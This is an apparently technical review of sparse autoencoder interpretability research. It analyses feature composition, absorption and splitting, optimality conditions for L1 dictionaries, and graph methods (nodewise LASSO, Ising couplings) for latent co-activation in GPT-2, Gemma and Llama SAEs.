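Suppose a token has two features of strength 1 in orthogonal directions $u$ and $v$. With one latent per feature, both latents fire at strength 1 and the L1 total is 2. A single composed latent for the combination can point along $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and reconstruct the same vector by firing at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the composed latent has the lower loss because its L1 total is smaller.

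Composing reduces the L1 penalty less when the features have similar directions. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, the composed latent has to fire at 1.90, which lowers the penalty by only 5 percent. In a JumpReLU SAE, composing replaces two active latents with one whatever the angle between the features, and in a TopK SAE it frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

A composed latent also has a fixed direction, so it can reconstruct the two features exactly only when their strengths keep the same ratio. If their strengths are 1 and 2, the nearest vector it can produce is 0.71 away from the target, which has length 2.24.

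The larger drawback is that combinations use up latents. Take the seven weekdays, each with or without a leading space:

| Code | Latents needed | Active per token | L1 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per day and per spacing | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| One latent per combination | 14 | 1 | 1.41 |

The GPT-2 cluster needs only eight latents because none of them marks the presence of a space. The difference in latent count grows quickly for larger sets. A hundred words in ten contexts need 110 latents if each word and each context has its own, but 1,000 if each combination does.

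The extra latents might lower the loss more if the dictionary used them for other features. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and all features have strength 1 and orthogonal directions. Switching the weekdays from parts to combinations lowers the loss by about 0.107 per weekday token, or 0.021 for each of the five extra latents. Giving one latent to a feature that the dictionary doesn't yet cover lowers the loss by 0.81 on every token with that feature. A latent is therefore better used on the uncovered feature unless that feature is at least 38 times rarer than weekday tokens.

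In a narrow dictionary, many uncovered features are common enough that a latent is better used for one of them than for a combination, so the SAE still represents weekdays in parts. In a wide dictionary, the remaining features are rare, and combinations become the better use of a latent. The SAE would switch from one code to the other as its dictionary widened, even though the model had not changed.

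### Composed latents in a two-dimensional model

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether trained SAEs learn composed latents. The data have two sets of two features, $x_1, x_2$ and $y_1, y_2$. Each sample contains one feature from each set, and the four possible pairs are equally common. A small network compresses these four numbers into two dimensions and then rebuilds them. It learned to place the features like the points of a compass, with $x_1$ opposite $x_2$ and $y_1$ opposite $y_2$. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations.

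If $x_1$ is east and $y_1$ is north, a composed latent for the pair points north-east. When the two features in a sample always had equal strength, the SAEs mostly learned such diagonals. In one set of five runs, only one run found any of the true features. When the strengths varied independently, nearly all the SAEs learned the diagonals cleanly, across a wide range of learning rates and penalties. Adding a penalty on latents with similar directions didn't help, because the four diagonals are as far apart as the four compass points.

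Readers of the post objected that the SAEs had not failed. When the strengths are equal, every sample lies on a diagonal, so nothing in the SAE's training data identifies $x_1$ or $y_1$ as a separate feature. Anders accepted this criticism of the equal-strength data.

A fairer test included samples with only one feature. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data and feature strengths varied independently, SAEs found the true features more often but not reliably. Based on the arithmetic, these failures seem to have a cause other than the sparsity penalty, though they look like strong evidence against it.

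Suppose the SAE has four latents and feature strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a sample with strengths $a$ and $b$, the sparsity penalty is $a + b$ if the latents lie on the compass points, where the true features are, and $\sqrt{2}$ times the larger strength if they lie on the diagonals. When every sample has two features, the average penalty is slightly lower for the diagonals (0.94) than for the compass points (1). When 75 percent of samples have only one feature, the average is clearly lower for the compass points (0.63) than for the diagonals (0.77), so an SAE that still learns the diagonals has failed to minimise its penalty.

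Demian Till, whose earlier argument about composed latents prompted the experiment, commented that few of the SAEs came close to the best solution even on the equal-strength data. Some of the composed latents may therefore come from poor training in a very small space.

The example is also unusually favorable to composed latents because, with two sets of two features, the true code and the composed code both need four latents. Limited width therefore doesn't favor the true code. With two sets of three features, the true code would need six latents and the composed code nine. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features as the sets grow and each pair becomes rarer than the individual features in it.

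### How a parent latent falls silent

Nested features lack this protection. Suppose a model has a general feature for dogs, with direction $p$, and a specific one for labradors, with direction $c$ orthogonal to $p$. Every labrador token has both features.

| Token | Separate latents | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Another dog | dog at 1 (cost 1) | dog at 1 (cost 1) |
| Labrador | dog at 1, labrador at 1 (cost 2) | labrador at 1.41 (cost 1.41) |

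In the absorbed code, the labrador latent points along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ and supplies the dog content, so the dog latent fires only for dogs that are not labradors. Both codes use two latents, so absorption is as favorable in a narrow dictionary as in a wide one. In the separate code, the dog latent fires whenever the labrador latent does, whereas in the absorbed code the two never fire together.

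Training can get from one code to the other in small steps. If the labrador latent's direction takes on a share $\alpha$ of the dog direction, the dog latent needs to supply only $1 - \alpha$ on labrador tokens. The total cost there is

$$1 - \alpha + \sqrt{1 + \alpha^2},$$

which falls from 2 at $\alpha = 0$ to 1.62 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\alpha = 1$. Every step along the way lowers the penalty. Halfway through, both latents fire, but the dog latent is at half strength. The parents that Grandien and colleagues saw weaken as their children strengthened fit this pattern. So do GPT-2's day latents, which are weaker when the missing-space hub is active.

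Tokens on which the child feature appears without its parent make absorption less favorable. If "Labrador" refers to the region of Canada, the labrador latent wrongly adds dog content, and the dog latent can't go below zero to remove it. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the fully absorbed code still has a lower loss than the separate one if fewer than about 20 percent of labrador tokens lack the dog feature. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the limit is about 2 percent.

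Absorption also needs an encoder that can keep the dog latent inactive on labradors while its decoder direction remains $p$. An encoder direction of $p - c$ does this, since it gives 1 for another dog and 0 for a labrador. A tied SAE can't do this because it uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, so a latent with decoder direction $p$ responds equally to labradors and other dogs.

Tying the weights rules out this mechanism, but it doesn't guarantee that the latents match the true features. In the example, a tied SAE could also reconstruct both tokens exactly with latents along $p + c$ and $p - c$. The sparsity penalty would then be 1.41 on each token, which is lower on average than with separate latents if labradors make up more than 41 percent of the dogs. The two latents would fire together on other dogs, and only the first would fire on labradors, so a researcher would get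 the relationship backwards.

A tied SAE with too few latents also mixes the features. If it has one latent for both the dog feature $p$ and the labrador feature $c$, and half of all dogs are labradors, the direction $p + 0.62c$ minimizes reconstruction error. Real dictionaries probably leave many features without their own latent, so this mixing may be common.

### Which latents can coexist at an optimum

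Dorrell (2026) turned the small-step argument into a general condition in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*. Dorrell analyses the L1 objective with no encoder, so each token can have whatever non-negative activations give the lowest loss. At a local optimum, no small change to the latents reduces the loss.

Let $u_j$ be the activation of latent $j$ divided by its average over all tokens, so that $u_j$ is 0 when the latent is silent. For a latent $d$ and any set $S$ of other latents, a local optimum requires

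$$1 - \cos(w_d, w_S) \in \mathrm{conv}\{\, u_S(t) : z_d(t) = 0 \,\}.$$

The left side lists 1 minus the cosine similarity between the decoder direction of $d$ and that of each latent in $S$. The right side is the convex hull of the activations of $S$ on the tokens $t$ where $d$ is silent. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every line segment between two points in the region. If $S$ contains only one latent, the hull is the interval from its lowest activation on those tokens to its highest.

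Now let $d$ be the dog latent and let $S$ contain only the labrador latent. Whenever the dog latent is inactive, the labrador latent is too, so $u_j$ is 0 on those tokens. The interval shrinks to the single point 0, and the condition becomes $1 - \cos\theta = 0$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. This holds only if the directions are identical. A latent that fires only when a latent with a different direction fires therefore can't be part of an optimal L1 dictionary.

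Mutually exclusive latents usually can. Suppose latent $j$ fires at a fixed strength on a share $q_j$ of tokens, no two latents fire together, and some tokens activate none of them. The condition for latent $k$ then reduces to

$$\sum_{j \neq k} q_j \,(1 - \cos\theta_{kj}) \le 1.$$

When the directions are at right angles, the left side is the combined firing rate of the other latents, which can't exceed 1. When the directions are opposed, the other latents together must be active on no more than half of all tokens. Exclusive latents fail if one of them is always active and their directions are at right angles or closer, but rare latents, such as those for the days of the week, are well within the limits.

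Dorrell uses this result to explain feature splitting and feature absorption as two ways of making a hierarchy exclusive. Splitting replaces the dog latent with one latent per breed. Absorption keeps the dog latent but stops it from firing on breeds that have their own latent, so it covers only the other dogs. In both cases, the breed latents no longer co-activate with a general dog latent, even if the model represents every labrador as a dog plus something else.

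If the labrador feature has no latent of its own and is present only when the dog latent is active, an optimal dictionary has to mix the labrador direction into the dog latent, however different the two directions are. A broad latent in a small dictionary may therefore contain parts of several more specific features.

The weekday cluster isn't a hierarchy in this strict sense, because the missing-space latent can fire without the Friday latent, as on "Tuesday" with no space, and the Friday latent can fire without it. An idealised version, with equal strengths and orthogonal directions, also satisfies the condition when all eight latents are included together. The theory therefore rules out a hub and spoke only if a spoke never fires without the hub, or the hub never fires without one particular spoke.

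### Unlimited width and no co-activation

The condition applies to a dictionary of a given size, but Dorrell also considers a dictionary with no limit on the number of latents. The lowest loss can then be reached with at most one active latent per token. If a token activates two latents with different directions, replacing them with a new latent that points directly at that token lowers the loss, as in the example of $u$ and $v$.

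The number of latents required depends on how many rays from the SAE's constant offset are needed to reach every activation vector that isn't very close to the offset. Tokens whose activations differ only in strength lie on the same ray and need only one latent. Tokens that combine two features in different ratios need different latents, so splitting can continue long after every feature has its own latent.

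Latents in an optimal L1 dictionary therefore co-activate only because the dictionary is too small to avoid it. In the GPT-2 width sweep, we should then expect clusters to disappear as dictionaries widen, even after correcting for chance, whether or not the model composes its concepts.

The penalty can also split a single feature into two latents that never fire together. Dorrell solved the case of one quantity that varies along a line. If the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of tokens, one latent is enough when the penalty is small. If it is at its minimum less often, the optimal SAE needs two latents with opposite directions, one for high values and one for low values.

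### A test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on an L1 SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On 65,024 tokens of web text similar to the SAE's training data, about 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5 percent of tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition, nor did any of the 77 million pairs obtained by lowering the cutoff to 0.2 percent.

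This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because one exception is usually enough for a pair to pass. If a child latent fires on 325 tokens and the parent fires on all but one of them, the interval stretches from zero to far above any value the condition could require, so a pair with 99.7 percent nesting would pass. The test shows that strict hierarchies are absent among the more frequent latents, but near-hierarchies could be common. The test also excluded most of the dictionary's latents because they were too rare.

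The results changed on text unlike the training data. In German and French, latents that respond to foreign words in English text fired so widely that the activations of ordinary grammar latents fell within theirs. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces fired throughout the indentation. It became the parent of a latent that responds to islands and beaches in English prose, even though the two never fired together in that prose. A co-activation graph built from code or foreign text could therefore contain hubs that appear only because the text differs from the SAE's training data.

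Applying the SAE to the wrong layer had a similar effect. When Dorrell applied the layer 8 SAE to activations from layer 6, 22 pairs violated the condition, and 18 of them had the same parent latent. That latent fires on 6 to 38 percent of tokens near the start of a passage with layer 8 activations, but on all of them with layer 6 activations.

### When theory guarantees recovery

The results so far show which dictionaries an SAE should avoid. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* instead gives conditions under which training finds all the true features. The main restriction on co-occurrence is

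$$\max_{i \neq j} \frac{\text{samples with both } i \text{ and } j}{\text{samples with } i} \ll \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of features. The fraction is the conditional probability of feature $j$ given feature $i$, and it must be small for every pair.

For 256 features, the threshold is 6.25 percent, and in a simulation with that many features in 48 dimensions and three features per sample, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the threshold. For 16,384 features, the threshold would be 0.8 percent. To stay below it, a missing space would have to accompany the Friday feature less than 0.8 percent of the time. The dog feature exceeds it because it accompanies the labrador feature 100 percent of the time.

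The guarantee therefore excludes the relationships that produce co-activation clusters. Features related in these ways might still be recovered, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The result is also specific to a training method in which the SAE has tied weights and no L1 penalty, and adjusts each latent's bias to reach a target firing rate. The accompanying proof that the features are unique still allows another dictionary to split one feature into several, so even where the guarantee holds, a group of latents could represent a single feature.

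Ordinary training can fail in a different way. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained L1 SAEs on 256 features placed at random in 64 dimensions, varying the share of features in parent-child pairs from none to all. In the two-feature case, the best dictionary provably has one latent for the parent and another for the parent and child together, as in the dog example. Plascencia looked for full recovery of the features and for merged latents of this kind.

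Neither occurred in 200 runs across ten combinations of settings, or in 3,300 faster runs that covered all 165 combinations. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents didn't match any feature. In one setting, training produced extensive co-activation even though the data had no nested features. Samples contained about eight features on average, while the SAE activated about 123 latents.

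Many of those activations may be tiny, because Plascencia counted anything above $10^{-8}$. The cutoff of 1.5 that Clarke and colleagues used for GPT-2 would probably remove the tiniest ones. The toy data are also more crowded, with one active feature for every eight dimensions, while GPT-2's SAEs activate around 40 latents in 768 dimensions, or one for every 19.

The experiment is weak evidence about nesting itself, because the SAEs failed even without nesting and because making a feature a child also made it 32 times rarer. It does show that an SAE can have very low reconstruction error and still be far from the theoretical optimum.

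### Hubs that an optimal L1 dictionary would not have

The weekday hub is compatible with Dorrell's condition, but the amounts cluster in Gemma 2 may not be. In the amounts cluster, the hub fired on every example phrase that activated a spoke. If that holds for all text, the spokes are strict children and an optimal L1 dictionary would have absorbed the hub's content into them. The hub could survive for several reasons, which lead to different predictions.

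The simplest explanation is that the nesting has exceptions. A few example phrases can't show that a spoke never fires alone, so a researcher would need to search millions of tokens for a case where it does. Finding one would satisfy the pairwise condition, but it wouldn't explain why absorption hadn't happened, since the sparsity penalty still favors absorption when the hierarchy is nearly perfect.

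A learned encoder is a more promising explanation. To silence a hub whenever one of its spokes fires, the encoder needs a negative component for each spoke, and these components can also suppress the hub on unrelated tokens. Hubs with many spokes should therefore stay active alongside their spokes more often than hubs with few. A direct test is to keep the decoder fixed and replace the encoder with a sparse-coding algorithm that finds the activations that minimize the loss for each token. If the hub then falls silent when a spoke fires, the encoder was responsible for the overlap.

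Limited dictionary width explains the weekday hub better than the amounts hub. Combinations of days and spacings need extra latents, so the weekday cluster should break up in wider dictionaries, starting with the most common combinations. Absorption needs no extra latents, so a wider dictionary wouldn't by itself remove the obstacle that had kept a strict hierarchy intact.

Overlap between the spokes could also limit absorption. "Most of" activates both the "some of" and "all of" latents. If each had absorbed all of the hub's content and both fired at full strength, they would add that content twice. Under an L1 penalty, each spoke could absorb about half of the content, which would leave the hub inactive on "most of" and at half strength on "some of" and "all of". The hub also fires on "many of" and "almost all of", which doesn't fit this prediction unless the spokes overlap only partially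 there. Measuring activation strengths on all these phrases would show whether this explanation is right.

The type of penalty may matter most. In Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, moving half of the hub's content into a spoke does not reduce the penalty, because both latents still count as active. The penalty falls only when the hub drops below its threshold, so training has no gradual path towards absorption. We expect JumpReLU hubs to be either near full strength or inactive, and L1 hubs to weaken gradually when their spokes fire. The weaker day latents in GPT-2's L1 SAE and the persistent amounts hub in Gemma fit this difference, but they are only two clusters from different models. A proper comparison would train both types of SAE on the same layer, with the same width and L0.

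Finally, training may have stopped short of the optimum. In that case, hubs should differ between SAEs trained from different random starting points. Longer training might remove them, but a hub that survives it could still be far from optimal. When Plascencia doubled the training time in one setting, the mismatched latents barely changed.

### What a surviving combination says about the model

Clarke and colleagues' argument from sparsity is weak for a narrow dictionary, where the SAE might share nine latents across the weekday cases only because another five would reduce the loss more if used for other features. Reconstruction error can help show whether the model itself builds the cases from shared directions. If the model gave each of the fourteen weekday cases its own direction, all at right angles, nine latents could span at most nine of the fourteen dimensions and would leave at least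 5/14, or 36 percent, of the squared length unexplained. If the model instead adds a day direction to a spacing direction, nine latents can reconstruct all fourteen cases exactly.

The penalty therefore hides composition more than it creates false signs of it. It can combine separate parts into one latent without losing accuracy, so the absence of a cluster is weak evidence that the model doesn't compose. If shared latents represent activations that aren't sums, they leave an error that researchers can measure. Shared latents that accurately reconstruct the tokens in their cluster are thus evidence that the activations are sums. Researchers have to measure the error on those tokens specifically, because an average over the whole dictionary could hide a bad fit on the weekdays.

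Even an exact reconstruction doesn't identify the parts that make up an activation. In the toy model of Anders and colleagues, the compass points and the diagonals reconstruct the same activations, and $p + c$ and $p - c$ reconstruct activations as exactly as dog and labrador do. How the sparsity penalties of these codes compare depends on how often each part occurs alone in the text, not on how the model uses the activation.

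## Conditional-dependence graphs of Gemma Scope latents

Two latents sometimes fire together just because each tends to fire with a third. Suppose latent A responds to legal writing, B to court procedure and C to old-fashioned phrasing, and B and C each have a correlation of 0.6 with A. If legal writing is all that connects B and C, their correlation with each other will be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A graph that links every pair with a correlation above 0.3 would link all three pairs, including B and C.

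Partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two latents after subtracting what the other latents predict about each. For B and C given A, it is

$$\rho_{BC\mid A} = \frac{0.36 - 0.6 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.6^2)(1 - 0.6^2)}} = 0,$$

so their edge disappears. A and B keep a partial correlation of 0.51 given C, and so do A and C given B. The triangle becomes a hub with two spokes.

Adjustment can change correlations this much in real data. In *Local graph estimation*, Melikechi, Dunson and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.228 between the Black share of a US county's population and its cancer mortality. The correlation fell to 0.053 after they adjusted for poverty.

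With many variables, the partial correlations come from the precision matrix $K$, the inverse of the covariance matrix:

$$\rho_{ij \mid \text{rest}} = \frac{-K_{ij}}{\sqrt{K_{ii} K_{jj}}}.$$

The covariance matrix mixes direct and indirect dependence, as *Joint Precision Neural Networks* (2026) explains. If the data are Gaussian, the precision matrix separates the two, and a zero entry in it means that two variables are independent given all the others.

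### One regression for each latent

A sample covariance matrix has no inverse when there are more variables than observations, and its inverse is noisy when there are only slightly fewer. *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) avoids the inversion by using regression. In the best linear prediction of variable $a$ from all the others, the coefficient on variable $b$ is $-K_{ab}/K_{aa}$, which is zero exactly when the partial correlation is zero. The variables with nonzero coefficients are therefore the neighbours of $a$ in the graph.

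Their method, nodewise LASSO, works as follows for latents:

1. Scale all latents to the same variance and choose one, $x_a$, as the target.
2. Predict it from the others by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2n}\Big\lVert x_a - \sum_{b \neq a} \theta_b x_b \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{b \neq a} |\theta_b|,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. The L1 penalty sets the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero.

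3. Record the latents with non-zero coefficients.
4. Repeat with every latent as the target.
5. Join two latents if each predicts the other. A looser version requires only one direction.

In the legal example with $\lambda = 0.1$, A has a coefficient of 0.5 in the regression for B. Subtracting A's contribution leaves 0.36 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06 for C to explain, which is below the penalty, so C's coefficient is zero.

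Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions also admits irrelevant variables, so estimating a graph requires a larger $\lambda$ than prediction does. The error rate of nodewise LASSO also varies widely, so it can't be inferred from the method alone. In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulation with 1,000 variables and 600 observations, nodewise LASSO found 1,109 of 1,747 true edges and added only two false ones. With 100 variables and 200 observations, Melikechi and colleagues got 23 true edges and 56 false ones.

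Researchers can also use sparse regression to look for circuits, the sets of components that jointly produce a model's behaviour. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses it because testing thousands of SAE latents by intervention would take too much computation.

### Screening candidates

Regressing each of a dictionary's 131,072 latents on all the others would require estimating about 17 billion coefficients, so researchers first choose a short list of candidate predictors for each latent.

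The forum post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, which applies nodewise LASSO to Gemma 2 27B, screens candidates by correlation. It converts each correlation to a Fisher z-score, whose sampling error depends little on the size of the correlation. It then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives, and keeps the strongest candidates for each latent.

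Screening by correlation can undermine the adjustment that follows. If A is missing from B's short list, the regression can't remove A's influence, and C may remain a predictor of B. Screening also drops pairs whose relationship appears only after adjustment. For example, two uncorrelated latents that each have a correlation of 0.6 with a third have a partial correlation of −0.56 when controlling for the third, but they would probably not appear on each other's lists.

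### What shuffled activations can rule out

Even with a good short list, some edges will appear by chance. The forum post estimates how many by running the procedure on 30 samples of web text and on a copy of each with every latent's activations shuffled separately. Shuffling breaks all links between latents, so any edge in a shuffled copy is false.

| Minimum number of samples with the edge | Edges in the real data | Edges expected from shuffling |
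|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| 30 | 302 | 0 |

Requiring an edge to appear in two samples rather than one lowers the estimated share of false edges from 96 percent to 3.5 percent.

The right cutoff depends on which edges a researcher wants to keep. An edge with a 10 percent chance of being detected in each sample has an 82 percent chance of appearing in at least two of 30 samples, while an edge with a 90 percent chance of being detected in each sample has only a 4 percent chance of appearing in all 30. The 302 edges at the bottom of the table would therefore appear in almost any sample of text, and many real but weaker edges are missing.

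However, shuffling tests for independence, while an edge in this kind of graph is supposed to show conditional dependence. Suppose the regression wrongly keeps the indirect edge between B and C. The shuffled copy has no such edge, because shuffling also destroys both latents' links with A. The false edge then appears repeatedly in the real data and passes the test. The 3.5 percent estimate therefore covers accidental edges but not indirect ones.

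A stricter null would remove only the direct link between two latents and preserve their relationships with the other latents. Model-X knockoffs, synthetic copies of variables that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses to select latents, work in roughly this way. They require a good model of how the variables depend on one another, which is hard to get for data like these. *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (2026) found that one test gave unreliable p-values on correlated gene-expression data, partly because its model of each gene given the others was wrong.

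### Pronouns, forms of "to be" and near-duplicates

The Gemma graph comes from a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 10 with an average L0 of 134. The forum post's manual inspection covered only the 302 edges that appeared in every sample. These edges connect 227 latents, or 0.17 percent of the dictionary.

| Component | Latents | Common theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | Mixed |
| 2 | 9 | Possessive pronouns |
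| 3 | 9 | Forms of "to be" with descriptive context |
| 4 | 7 | "Which", "who" or "that" before a verb |
| 5 | 5 | "Has been", alone or before particular words |
| 6 | 5 | Negations such as "not" and "didn't" |

The themes are mostly grammatical, possibly because of the 30-out-of-30 requirement. Pronouns and forms of "to be" occur in almost any sample of English, but a sample may contain too few examples of a rare topic to detect its edges.

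Community detection splits the large component into groups that are harder to interpret. One covers names and places, and another covers phrases with "the" and a noun. Two catch-all groups mix technical jargon, legal language, code and names. A small group covers the digit 2 as a prefix in different contexts.

If the six components in the table are the only ones that aren't tiny, the remaining 94 latents belong to tiny components. The author left these latents out of the inspection because most seemed to be near-duplicates with very similar decoder directions. So about 40 percent of the latents in the most stable part of the graph may be there because the SAE learned nearly the same latent more than once.

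Nodewise LASSO may also be isolating them. Suppose the SAE has two near-copies of B, with a correlation of 0.95 between them and 0.6 between each copy and A. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the regression for one copy gives the other a coefficient of 0.85. A's remaining correlation with the first copy is then 0.6 − 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.09, which is below $\lambda$, so A gets a coefficient of zero. The same happens for the other copy. Since an edge requires prediction in both directions, A loses its links to both copies, and they form a component of two, whereas a pairwise graph would have kept all three connected.

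### Web text and biology text

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies a similar three-part method to Gemma Scope SAEs. The method screens candidates by their support, presumably the set of tokens on which each latent is active, then runs nodewise LASSO and calibrates the edges by resampling. The text comes from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and WMDP-bio, the biology part of a hazardous-knowledge benchmark.

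The abstract describes the resulting graphs as sparse, stable under resampling and modular. It also reports that many latents have neighbours with related meanings, and that some of the organisation appears in both corpora and some in only one. These claims are qualitative, since the abstract gives no edge counts, modularity scores or overlap figures. The forum post's numbers for a single SAE can't replace those missing figures.

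The overlap between the two graphs matters because changing the text can create or remove an edge even when the model and the SAE stay the same. Suppose two latents each fire on 10 percent of tokens in biology text and 0.1 percent elsewhere, and fire independently of each other within each kind of text. Their correlation is zero in a corpus that is entirely biology. If only 5 percent of the corpus is biology, they fire together about 14 times as often as independence predicts, and their correlation is 0.08. A latent for biology as a whole could account for this association in the regression, but only if the dictionary has one and screening keeps it.

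Missed edges can also look like differences between corpora. If two corpora had identical graphs and the method found 63 percent of the edges in each, as in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulation, about 37 percent of the edges found in one would be missing from the other. *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* (2026) deals with this by jointly estimating two networks of 71 inflammatory proteins, one for people who later developed lung cancer and one for matched controls. The same approach would suit FineWeb and WMDP-bio.

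Edges found in both corpora are less likely to come from the topics of either one, but they don't show that the model combines separate features. Both graphs use the same dictionary, so if the SAE has split a feature into latents that fire together, those latents will probably do so in both biology papers and ordinary web pages.

### The weak match with directions and raw correlations

The ICML paper also reports that neither decoder cosine similarity nor raw correlation explains the graphs well. The forum post reports only a weak relationship between edge strength and cosine similarity among its stable edges.

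That comparison leaves out the pairs with no edge. Two random directions in the 4,608 dimensions of Gemma 2 27B typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.015 of zero. If most joined pairs had similarities between 0.2 and 0.9, their directions would be far more alike than those of random pairs, even if edge strength didn't rise with similarity within that range. The near-duplicates suggest that direction matters for at least some edges. A fairer test would compare joined pairs with unjoined pairs that have similar firing rates.

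If the method removes indirect edges, we would hope to see a weak match with raw correlation. But the match would also be weak if near-duplicates displaced genuine neighbours, as they do in the example with two copies of B. The forum post's graph depends on correlation in any case, because every edge in it first had to pass a correlation screen.

### Latents that are almost always zero

For Gaussian data, a zero in the precision matrix corresponds to conditional independence. Latent activations are never negative, and in the Gemma dictionary the average latent is zero on 99.9 percent of tokens. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that adding some long-tailed noise to Gaussian data barely increased the share of false edges, but SAE activations are much further from Gaussian than their data was.

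Their penalty formula shows how badly the assumption can fail. It is meant to keep the chance of joining any two unrelated parts of the graph below a chosen level, such as 5 percent. With 131,072 latents and 10,000 tokens, the formula excludes predictors whose correlation with the target is below about 0.07. But if two unrelated latents each fire on ten of those tokens and happen to share one, their correlation is 0.10. If every latent fired that often, about 86 million pairs, or 1 percent, would share a token by chance. Shuffling is a better guide here because it uses the latents' actual firing patterns.

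Shuffling doesn't help when one latent depends on a combination of others. Suppose A and B fire independently, each on 10 percent of tokens. C and D fire only where A and B are both active, each on a random half of those tokens. Given A and B, C carries no further information about D. But partial correlation controls for A and B by linear regression, which can only add their effects and so can't represent "both". The correlation between C and D is 0.50, and their partial correlation given A and B is still 0.45. Such combinations do occur in practice. For example, the appellant latent in Shen and colleagues' SAE behaves like an "and" of its three parents. An Ising model describes on-off data directly, which avoids the Gaussian assumption, but it needs extra terms for this kind of combination.

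### Common causes that no latent captures

Nodewise LASSO can adjust only for latents in the dictionary. If the SAE had no latent for legal writing, B and C would keep their correlation of 0.36, and the graph would connect them directly. The same would happen if a researcher removed the legal latent beforehand because it fired too often.

An imperfect latent causes a milder version of this problem. Suppose the model has a feature for legal writing, and the SAE's latent for it has a correlation of 0.8 with the feature. The latent's correlations with B and C fall from 0.6 to 0.48, and the partial correlation between B and C becomes

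$$\frac{0.36 - 0.48^2}{1 - 0.48^2} = 0.17.$$

With enough text, the regression would detect this as an edge. Feature absorption could increase the error by preventing the legal latent from activating on some legal text.

This makes it harder to use these graphs to tell composition from splitting. If the SAE splits one feature between two latents that fire together, the feature is their common cause, and the edge between them may remain if no other latent represents that feature well enough to account for their dependence. Two separate features that a model combines freely may have no edge, because neither helps predict the other, so the graph can miss a genuine combination.

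## Mutually exclusive latents in Llama 3.1 8B

When an SAE splits one feature into latents that fire on different inputs, those latents rarely or never fire together. Mutual exclusion can therefore be the most direct sign of splitting in co-activation counts, but a graph that links only positively associated latents omits it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, an April 2026 study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, also includes negative links, which represent exclusion. The researchers fitted both kinds of link between the latents of an SAE for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B and used both to group the latents.

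### Why exclusion is hard to see

Latents A and B from the earlier example fire on 200 and 100 of 10,000 tokens. If they are independent, there is a 13 percent chance that they never fire on the same token, so zero overlap is weak evidence of exclusion. An overlap of 80, however, would be overwhelming evidence of a positive link.

With a million tokens and the same firing rates, the expected overlap is 200, and an overlap of zero would be decisive. Phi, however, would stay at −0.014, because its lowest possible value for two rare latents depends only on their firing rates:

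$$\phi_{\min} = -\sqrt{\frac{p_A\, p_B}{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}}.$$

More text makes that value more certain (it goes from 1.4 to 14 standard errors below zero) but doesn't move it further from zero, so a graph that requires a phi of at least 0.1 in magnitude would always miss the pair. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which uses phi to judge whether a training method gives latents that are harder to break down, argues that changes in firing rates alone can't change the score. This is true of independent latents, whose phi is always zero, but not of mutually exclusive ones. If A and B each fired a tenth as often and still never fired together, their phi would be −0.0014.

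The Llama SAE has 32,768 latents, with about 64 active per token. If all of them fired equally often, two unrelated latents would fire together once every 262,144 tokens on average. After about 790,000 tokens, there would still be a 5 percent chance that a given unrelated pair had never fired together. With 537 million pairs in the dictionary, the expected number of unrelated pairs that never fire together would drop below one only after about 5.3 million tokens.

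### Fields and couplings

The Goodfire study uses the pairwise Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets and which neuroscientists use to describe groups of neurons. Each latent $i$ has a value $s_i$ of +1 on tokens where it is active and −1 elsewhere. The probability of a whole pattern of active and silent latents is

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

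The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to be on or off together, and negative if one tends to be off when the other is on. With only two latents, the model gives these weights to the four possible cases:

| | B active | B silent |
|---|---|---|
| A active | $e^{J + h_A + h_B}$ | $e^{-J + h_A - h_B}$ |
| A silent | $e^{-J - h_A + h_B}$ | $e^{J - h_A - h_B}$ |

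Multiplying the two cases where A and B agree and dividing by the product of the two where they differ cancels the fields and leaves $e^{4J}$. The coupling is therefore a quarter of the log odds ratio:

$$J = \frac{1}{4} \ln \frac{n_{11}\, n_{00}}{n_{10}\, n_{01}}.$$

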